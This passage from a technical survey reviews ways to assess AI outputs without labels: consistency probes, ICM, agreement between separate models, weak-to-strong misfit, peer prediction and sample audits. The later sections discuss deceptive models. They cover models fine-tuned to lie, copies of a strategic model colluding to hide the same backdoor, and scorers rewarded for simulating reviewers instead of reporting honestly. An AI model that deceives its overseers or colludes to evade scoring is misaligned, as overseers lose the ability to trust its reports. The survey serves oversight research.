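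Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this works for any way of dividing questions into two groups. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the others, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first part of the loss is then [h − h]² = 0. The second part is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because one of them is always 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible, whatever h stands for.

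They also prove a version for probes with intermediate probabilities. Given any trained probe and any desired set of verdicts, they replace both of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its verdict differs from the desired one. The first part of the loss doesn't change, because the sum of the two probabilities stays the same distance from 1. The second part doesn't change either, once they correct a flaw that made the original formula favour low probabilities.

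The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. Truth might still be the feature that training usually finds. So the researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran experiments with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and two versions of a smaller model.

The first experiment tested whether CCS could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It did well until the researchers added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. Its accuracy on the reviews then fell to about 50 percent, and many of the 50 probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt reported what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. With an instruction-tuned version of the smaller model, the effect was clear only when the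 prompt repeated her view several times.

In another experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion of the text being classified. Alice identified the topics of short texts, and because she disliked capitalism, she always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for companies but did well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the film-review experiment might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself. Even then, the probe would not be detecting truth.

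They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. PCA does not use consistency, yet the two methods usually gave similar answers. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whichever feature is most prominent, and that the consistency requirement has little effect on which feature it finds.

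More demanding consistency checks could exclude features like "Banana". But Farquhar and colleagues expect the beliefs of people and groups to remain a problem, because these are also fairly consistent and a language model needs to represent them to predict text. They think many features could look like truth, since internet text reflects different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Burns had suggested there would be only a few, so people could examine each one and pick the right one. Nobody has counted these features, but the reviewers' opinion is an obvious candidate for one of them.

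### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more successful method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that fit together. The pretrained model labels examples without seeing any human labels, and the researchers then fine-tune it on its own labels.

ICM prefers labels that the model can predict from one another. This is "mutual predictability": hide one label, show the model all the other labelled examples, and see how much probability it gives to the hidden one. The full score is

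score = α × (sum of log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The researchers illustrate this with four claims about which behaviour is more harmless:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

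With invented probabilities, three sets of labels might compare as follows:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | Sum of logs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The second set contains no contradictions, but it marks both honesty and cheating as harmless, so seeing some of its labels doesn't help the model predict the others. The third set is the most predictable, because a model that has seen three "true" labels predicts another. ICM needs its rule against contradictions to exclude this set.

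Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and have the model label it, using the current labelled examples as a guide.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the combinations that don't contradict each other and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it improves the overall score. If it lowers the score by an amount D, keep it with probability e^(−D/T).

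The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search has a 61 percent chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 when T is 10, but less than a 1 percent chance when T is 1. This lets it recover from a poor start early on and become more selective later. The search can also revisit examples that already have labels, so the model can correct earlier mistakes.

The table compares fine-tuning on ICM's labels with fine-tuning on the benchmarks' labels and with CCS. The numbers are percentages of test items judged correctly. For the last task, the models were given the labels as examples in a prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them.

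| Task | Benchmark labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer to a trick question true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | not tested |

In the Alpaca row, each training label comes from one person and each test label from a majority vote of four people. ICM's advantage there is real but small, and it shows only better agreement with other people's judgments.

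The blog task is the most relevant to judging things that people can't. Five annotators were right about only 60 percent of the test pairs, while the model reached about 80 percent without labels. The human labels were also perfectly consistent, so consistent labels can still often be wrong. But pretraining text contains a lot of writing by people whose gender the model could infer, so this ability may be unusually easy to elicit.

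Wen and colleagues also used ICM with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 comparisons between responses. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model built from the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products, then scored both assistants with a third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus. On average the two assistants did equally well, but the one trained with ICM labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. This is impressive for training without human preference labels, though the comparison depends on the accuracy of the third reward model.

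The researchers tested ICM on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, asking which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poems with the sun. They conclude that ICM can only bring out concepts that are already "salient" to the model, meaning prominent in how it understands the task.

### Simpler methods do much of the work

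In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including ICM co-author Fabien Roger, tried to find out which parts of ICM matter. They reported that putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so they probably help by showing the model what kind of question it faces and what form the answer should take.

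Bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples and those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, helped further. Combined with a rule that removes contradictions, it closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap, and 91 to 99 percent in fine-tuning. None of these methods directly optimizes mutual predictability, but bootstrapping may increase it because each new label is based on earlier ones.

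This makes ICM's results less surprising. If a model reaches most of its performance on a benchmark when prompted with random labels, it could already identify the task and do it. We can't learn from those benchmarks what happens when something strongly pushes the model to answer a different question.

The results also depended on the size of the training set. The original experiments used about 2,000 examples. With around 30,000, correct labels raised fine-tuned accuracy by roughly 10 points, while accuracy with the unsupervised methods rose less, stayed the same, or fell to nearly 50 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new from training on that many correct labels. It can learn much less from labels it produces itself.

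They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment had used the right answers. Its consistency rule treated two answers to a question as contradictory if one was actually true and the other false. So when several answers were all false, the rule called for giving them the same label, and one obviously false answer could be enough to label the rest false. The 90.9 percent in the table therefore depends partly on information that developers wouldn't have.

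The researchers had difficulty reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before it had labelled 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65 percent and fell to about 60. As in OpenAI's experiments, stopping at the peak would have required knowing the right answers. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, one of ICM's authors had independently replicated the original findings with different code and another model.

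### When truth is not the most prominent feature

The benchmarks so far are easy in three ways. Truth is the most prominent feature of the data, true and false items are about equally common, and every item has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They gave each method unlabelled examples of the task, correct labels for a much easier task, and a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The model had to judge each item without writing out its reasoning.

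| Method | Labels it uses | How it judges an item |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | Compares the model's probabilities of "true" and "false" |
| Random examples | Random | Does the same after examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapped examples | The model's own | Does the same after examples that the model labelled earlier |
| CCS | None | Uses a probe trained for consistency and confidence |
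| PCA | None | Uses the direction in which activations vary most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels for easy items | Uses a probe trained on statements about which number is larger |

The researchers also included probes pointing in random directions as a baseline. For comparison, they measured how well a prompt and a probe did with correct labels for the task itself.

The researchers added a competing feature to pairs of solutions to GSM8K math problems, one right and one wrong, by changing something unrelated to correctness. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. The professor's opinion was probably the most prominent of these features to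 the model, and it is also the most similar to the reviewers' opinion of a program.

Two other datasets had competing features without anyone adding them. One of them, LIAR, contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method answered that question. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning more closely than correctness. So most of these methods found a probe like the leaning probe in the worked example above.

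In Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites, the competing features were toxicity and sexual explicitness. Even when the prompt clearly asked about explicitness, the predictions from every method except bootstrapped examples followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

#### Data with few or no bad examples

Developers looking for backdoors would have almost only safe programs to train on. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands. Some came from a model doing its assigned job, and others from a model secretly trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The training data were 50, 99 or 100 percent safe.

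When the data were 99 or 100 percent safe, no method that relied on them had an AUROC above 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used the unbalanced data, reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Results were already poor with balanced data, which *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, attributes to features such as answer length.

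Even these scores may be slightly too high, because more than half of the safe sequences included at least one command from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did. A method could have used that difference to tell them apart without recognizing anything malicious.

On mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with balanced data when all the training solutions were wrong, but significantly worse when all of them were right. The researchers found the first result surprising, because subtracting the averages should have removed most of the information about truth. Someone looking for rare faults would realistically face the second case, since nearly all the available examples are good.

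#### Questions without an answer

A trustworthy scorer should be confident about questions it can answer and uncertain about the rest. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no objectively correct label. They measured relative confidence as

½ × Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

where the second variance gives the two groups equal weight. Suppose both groups have the same average score. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores a variance of 0.25, the result is 2/2.125, or 94 percent. If both have a variance of 4, it is 50 percent, and the scorer is no more decisive about mathematics than about politics.

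Every method scored below 60 percent, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS failed because it learned to separate mathematical items from political ones. More worryingly, Canavan and colleagues report that with bootstrapped examples, the model ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its earlier labels served as examples for its later ones, so a tendency could become a rule without creating any contradictions.

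The researchers admit that the mixture is artificial, because the two kinds of item look so different. But a scorer with the same fault could give 0.97 to a question it had no way of answering.

#### Two remedies

The researchers tried combining methods that use no labels with methods trained on easy labels. They hoped that unlabelled data would reveal which concepts matter in the hard task, and that the easy labels would then exclude the irrelevant concepts. One version trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels at the same time.

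They also tried ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. One kind, based on consensus, added probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the others on more than half of the examples. Another kind gave more weight to probes that did well on easy labels. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

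Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political-leaning trap in LIAR but not the toxicity trap in Civil Comments. Consensus can't correct a mistake that most of the probes share. Neither normalizing activations differently nor rescaling the probes before combining them helped.

Canavan and colleagues warn that a bad method may look fine until it fails catastrophically, because people need these methods most where they have no right answers from the same kind of task. They give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Someone who chose a method for its results on ordinary mathematics problems would have no warning that it was tracking political leaning or answer length instead of correctness.

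The study didn't test any method that fine-tunes the model, so it doesn't cover weak-to-strong training or the full form of ICM. OpenAI's confidence loss resembles the confidence term in CCS, which is a reason to expect similar failures, though nobody has shown them on these datasets. Fine-tuning could also make truth more prominent, as it seemed to do in OpenAI's experiments.

The study also did not include scheming models, which might interfere with elicitation on purpose, or more sophisticated consistency checks of the kind Leike lists. His argument is mainly about models that lie deliberately and the checks that might catch them, so its central claim remains largely untested.

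## Agreement and disagreement between separate models

Developers could put each question to several separate models, perhaps from different companies, instead of comparing one model's answers with each other. If the models make unrelated mistakes, developers can calculate each model's accuracy from the answers alone, without knowing which are correct. The calculated accuracy can be much too high if the models share mistakes.

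### Calculating accuracy from agreement

Suppose two scorers give yes-or-no verdicts and are right with probabilities p and q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of this is

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

This is one equation with two unknowns, but a third scorer makes it three equations with three unknowns. Suppose scorers X and Y agree about 74 percent of programs, X and Z about 66 percent, and Y and Z about 62 percent. Write x, y and z for twice each scorer's accuracy minus 1. Then

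xy = 0.48, xz = 0.32, yz = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives x² = 0.64, so x is 0.8 and X is right 90 percent of the time. Then y is 0.6 and z is 0.4, so Y is right 80 percent of the time and Z 70 percent.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Scorers that were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree exactly as often as scorers that were right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, so the estimate depends on assuming that the scorers are right more often than wrong.

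*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends this idea to any number of yes-or-no classifiers. It uses the covariance between two classifiers' verdicts, which measures how much they vary together. Covariance is more suitable than plain agreement for rare faults such as backdoors. Two scorers that call every program safe always agree, but their covariance is zero, so their agreement isn't counted as evidence that they are accurate.

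In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated accuracy from how often models agreed and from logical rules, such as that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes. On four real datasets, their estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy. The researchers needed correct labels to check this, as Garg and colleagues did for their confidence-based estimates.

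### A shared blind spot

Now suppose three scorers share a blind spot. They are all wrong about the same 20 percent of programs, perhaps those with backdoors split across several files. On the other 80 percent, each is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Any two scorers then agree about

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.856

or 85.6 percent of programs. The formula gives (2p − 1)² = 0.712, so p is about 0.92. The scorers' real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent.

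Unanimous verdicts would be especially misleading. If three scorers really were each 92 percent accurate and made independent mistakes, they would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time when they all agreed, but these three are right only about 74 percent of the time in that case.

If the scorers had all been right about the 20 percent instead of all wrong, their verdicts would not change, but their accuracy would be 92 percent. No analysis of the verdicts could tell these two cases apart. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) warns that methods that assume judges are independent overcount agreement, and it models the dependence between them. Modeling this dependence can help when only some judges share a mistake, but it can't reveal a mistake that all of them share.

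The general relationship, which *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives in a slightly different form, shows what is missing:

accuracy of X = agreement + error rate of Y − 2 × share of items both get wrong

In the example this is 0.856 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.208 = 0.72. With three scorers there are three equations and six unknowns (three error rates and three rates of shared error). Assuming independence removes the three rates of shared error as unknowns.

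The formula sometimes gives an impossible accuracy, which shows that the mistakes weren't independent. Suppose X disagrees with Y about 10 percent of programs and with Z about a different 10 percent, so that Y and Z disagree about 20 percent. The formula then gives X an accuracy of 101.6 percent. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a stricter test. Accuracy on a finite set of items is a ratio of whole numbers, so if the formula gives an irrational number, the mistakes can't be exactly independent on that set. But chance alone makes real counts slightly uneven, so this test would also reject many scorers whose dependence is harmless.

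A safer approach is to drop the assumption that errors are independent and accept a range of answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) finds every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their verdicts, including those with correlated errors. For example, if two scorers disagree about whether 30 of 100 programs are correct, they can't both be right about more than 85. Like a consistency check, this method can show that a scorer is inaccurate but not that it is accurate.

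### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both missed, about 22 percent of the test.

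Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent scorers that are each 90 percent accurate on yes-or-no questions should agree 82 percent of the time. If they agree 91 percent of the time, they exceed that rate by 9 points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" introduces a version of this measure, called CAPA, that also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across the 130 models it compared, more accurate models were more similar to models from other developers. The paper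 warns that people may rely more on AI judges just as those judges' blind spots become more alike.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in current models used as judges. They estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with

n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Their main group of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. They also compared groups of judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for reward models:

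| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth this many independent judges | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies but made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models increased the independent evidence, though the three leading models alone still had the most accurate majority vote. Low correlation doesn't guarantee a reliable majority vote. When a mistake was confined to a subgroup of judges, measured correlation could fall while majority votes became less reliable.

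Part of the correlation could come from items that are hard for all models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) allows for this by simulating judges that vote independently once the correct label and the item's difficulty are fixed, then comparing their majority vote with that of the real judges. Hossain and colleagues instead used the open models' results to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation between leading models on RewardBench hardly changed.

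Wrong labels in the tests are a more serious complication. Suppose two judges are each right 95 percent of the time, independently, and 4 percent of a test's labels are wrong. Measured against those labels, the judges would appear about 91 percent accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.40. In most of their apparent shared mistakes, both judges would be right and the label wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random and found little effect on their estimate for the ten open judges, but those judges make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels matter less. The correlation of 0.56 may therefore overstate how many real mistakes the leading models share.

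Disputed labels can also make separate models' errors correlate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria, and disagreement among the human raters among the possible causes, but its data can't distinguish between them.

### When voting helps

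Results from voting experiments vary widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models gave the right answer to 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model got 90.5 percent right. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often didn't select that answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

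*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports the opposite. It uses agreement among models from different families to choose between candidate answers. This was the best method on all seven of its benchmarks, apart from an ideal method with access to the right answers. In a repeat with answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, the method beat choosing that model's own most common answer by 20 percentage points on a 2024 mathematics exam. The paper also finds that the models share some errors that consensus doesn't remove.

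The form of the answer probably explains some of this difference. Two models that make unrelated mistakes on a mathematics problem will rarely reach the same wrong number, so agreement is good evidence that both are right. If the question is whether a program is safe, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are wrong will always agree. The developers would learn more by asking each model to locate and explain possible faults than by counting votes for "safe", although two models could still miss the same fault.

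Shared mistakes also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. They underrate more accurate models, because a judge can mark a right answer as wrong. A weak scorer can therefore underestimate a strong model's accuracy.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges score 39 models. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71 percent and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67 percent, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent. Using a different model as the judge therefore does not prevent favouritism if the two models make similar mistakes.

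### When a student disagrees with its teacher

Disagreement can also be good news, because a student that disagrees with its teacher may have left out some of the teacher's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the misfit inequality mentioned earlier needs no leftover term, so the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees:

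teacher's error ≥ student's error + misfit

Here the errors and the misfit are all average squared differences between scores, and anyone can calculate the misfit without knowing the correct scores.

The proof is geometric. Treat each possible set of scores as a point in space, so that the squared distance between two points measures how much the scores differ. The student can only produce some of these sets of scores. It trains on the teacher's scores, so it ends up at the point in its own region that is closest to the teacher. The proof then takes three steps:

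1. Assume that the correct scores are somewhere in the student's region, and that the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
2. At the student's point, consider the angle between the line to the teacher and the line to the correct scores. If it were less than 90 degrees, the student could move a little towards the correct scores and get closer to the teacher. It is already as close as it can get, so the angle is at least 90 degrees.
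3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct scores is then at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which are the student's error and the misfit.

For example, suppose two programs differ only in their variable names. The correct score for both is 2, but the teacher gives them 1 and 4. The student always gives such programs the same score, so the closest it can get to the teacher is 2.5 for both. The teacher's average squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, the student's is 0.25, and the misfit is 2.25. The student is more accurate because it can't reproduce the teacher's mistaken distinction between the programs.

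If the programs' correct scores are 1 and 4, the student still gives both 2.5 and the misfit is still 2.25. But the teacher is now exactly right and the student's error is 2.25, so the student is worse than the teacher by the full amount of the misfit. The theorem doesn't apply because the correct scores are outside the student's region. As in Li and Cai's example, we can't tell from the two models' scores alone whether the student has improved on the teacher.

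Charikar and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the student has poorer internal features than its teacher. In their experiments with artificial data, the misfit then measured how much worse the student was than its teacher. The same thing happened when they gave both networks much less pretraining data, because the eight-layer student then learned poorer features than its two-layer teacher. So developers can't tell from a model's size whether its disagreement with a teacher is a good sign.

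In experiments on artificial data, molecular properties and essay scores, the gain was close to the misfit when the student had better features. A version of the theorem allows for limited training data and for correct scores slightly outside the student's region, but it adds error terms that can be large. On one set of molecules, the teacher's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while the student's actual error was 1.39.

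Yes-or-no verdicts are harder to handle because the theorem uses squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to the logarithmic penalty usually used to train classifiers. If the student's region isn't convex, the extension uses a combination of several strong models and adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. The extended theorem limits the penalty but not the number of wrong verdicts. If a student and teacher disagree about 20 of 100 programs, exactly one of them is right about each of those 20, so the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 20 percentage points below the teacher's to 20 points above it.

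Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and found that students improved more on tasks where they had less in common with their teachers before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. They suggest that students learn some of what their teachers know as well as using their own prior knowledge. Trained students correctly answered 42 percent of the test items that their teacher got right and the strong ceiling model got wrong. Some of those successes may be due to chance differences between training runs, and the researchers say they haven't shown cause and effect. But if similarity does limit the gain, weak-to-strong training may work less well as models become more alike.

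### How peer prediction rewards honesty

Peer prediction pays people for their reports when nobody can check them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarizes it, the method rewards a report according to how well it predicts the report of another, randomly chosen participant. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a version of it to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. A second model, the expert, then predicts the answer of a third, the target. The source's score is

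log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where both probabilities come from the expert. The source gets a positive score if seeing its answer makes the target's answer less surprising.

Suppose half of all programs are unsafe, and two models each form an impression that is right 80 percent of the time, independently. If the source thinks a program is unsafe, the chance that the target thinks so too is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Suppose the target is honest and the expert knows these figures. An honest report of "unsafe" then earns on average

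0.68 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.5) ≈ 0.07

A false report of "safe" earns about −0.21 because it leads the expert to expect the wrong answer. So each model does best by being honest if the other is too. This is called an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own.

Peer prediction has equilibria other than honest reporting, and honest reporting may not give the highest score. The table shows each model's average score when both models follow the same rule. A fixed expert always assumes that the models are honest, and an adaptive expert has learned which rule they follow. In the last row, the models predict the security reviewers' verdicts perfectly, and the reviewers call half of the programs unsafe.

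| What both models report | Fixed expert | Adaptive expert |
|---|---|---|
| Their honest impression | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The opposite of their impression | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| "Safe" every time | 0.31 | 0 |
| What the security reviewers would think | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Their theorem assumes that everyone shares the same initial beliefs and that the expert adapts. In their experiments, the expert adapts only partly, by reading three earlier questions with both models' answers before it predicts.

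The last row is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem compares an honest answer only with answers that a model could derive from it, not with reports based on other information the model has. This omission matters for scoring because two strong models may have uncertain and differing estimates of whether a program is safe but be able to predict exactly what the reviewers would conclude. Peer prediction would then give them higher scores for acting as human simulators.

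Even honest models can share a false belief. Peer prediction would reward them for reporting it, because each report would predict the others well.

A second theorem allows participants and experts to start with different beliefs. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs are all drawn from the same population. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their answers.

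### Training an 8B model with a 0.135B expert

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used an expert with 135 million parameters to train a model with 8 billion. They first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The questions came from existing tests in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

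This training restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive fine-tuning had removed. It also worked better than training on an ordinary judge's scores, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Getting a useful reward from such a small expert is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers had told only one of them to deceive, so most of the answers were honest attempts. The model was also recovering an ability it had before the deceptive fine-tuning. Peer prediction training had little effect on ordinary Llama models, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can make a model more accurate than it was originally.

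Qiu and colleagues also report that peer prediction gets better at exposing deception as the expert gets weaker relative to the participants, a pattern they call inverse scaling. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a strong expert can predict the target's answer by solving the problem itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a false one misleads it badly.

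The detailed results are less regular. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model above the deceptive version on 80 percent of questions. A 7-billion-parameter expert did so on about 75 percent, both for that model and for a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The scores also correlated only weakly with whether an individual answer was correct. The correlation was 0.19 for a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 for a 7-billion-parameter one, which means the larger expert tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. For an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge, the correlation was 0.24.

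The choice of expert therefore matters. The researchers recommend trying several on tasks with known answers, though an expert that works well there may not work as well on questions without them. Peer prediction scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics and physics but hardly at all in the humanities, and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy.

The experiments provide little evidence about strategic models, because none of the deceptive participants was trying to work out how the scoring worked and exploit it. Most were instructed to give false but convincing answers, and others had been fine-tuned on false answers. The closest case to deception that arose in training was a model from the disputed RLHF experiment on misleading people.

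Coordination among deceptive participants is the more serious threat, and a small test of it had mixed results. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were inconsistent when three were. With the smaller expert, a participant would usually gain by switching to honesty while the others kept their answers.

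Copies of one strategic model could give the same deceptive answer without communicating, because each copy could predict the others' answers. If the developers used several copies of their strongest model to score the million-line program, they might all hide the same backdoor, and peer prediction could reward them for agreeing.

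## Checking a sample of answers by costly, delayed or assisted means

If every copy of a model hides the same backdoor, comparing the copies won't reveal it, but an expert might find it. Experts can't check every answer, because each check may take days and some answers are too hard for anyone to check. Developers can still have experts check a random sample and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

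### What a clean audit proves

If experts check 300 answers drawn at random from a much larger set and find no errors, the developers can be 95 percent confident that the set's error rate is below about 1 percent. If the true error rate were e, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − e)^300, which drops to 5 percent when e is about 0.01. If the experts find one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent. When they find none, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 checks without an error.

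An error rate of 1 percent allows 100 wrong answers in 10,000. The overall error rate can also be the wrong thing to measure. If one program in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scorer that labels every program safe is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, and the audit has a 74 percent chance of finding no errors. To measure how many backdoors a scorer misses, developers need plenty of programs that contain one, and they will usually have to plant the backdoors themselves.

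The 1 percent applies only to the set that the experts sampled. Suppose nobody can ever check 30 percent of the answers, and the 300 came from the other 70 percent. In the worst case, every uncheckable answer is wrong:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100% = 30.7%

So the guaranteed limit for the whole set is about 31 percent, and further checks of the checkable answers can't bring it below 30 percent. The experts can hide this by accident if they replace each sampled answer they can't settle with another one, because they will still report 300 checks and no errors. They should also report how many answers they skipped, so that readers can estimate how many answers nobody can check.

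### Correcting a scorer with a few expert labels

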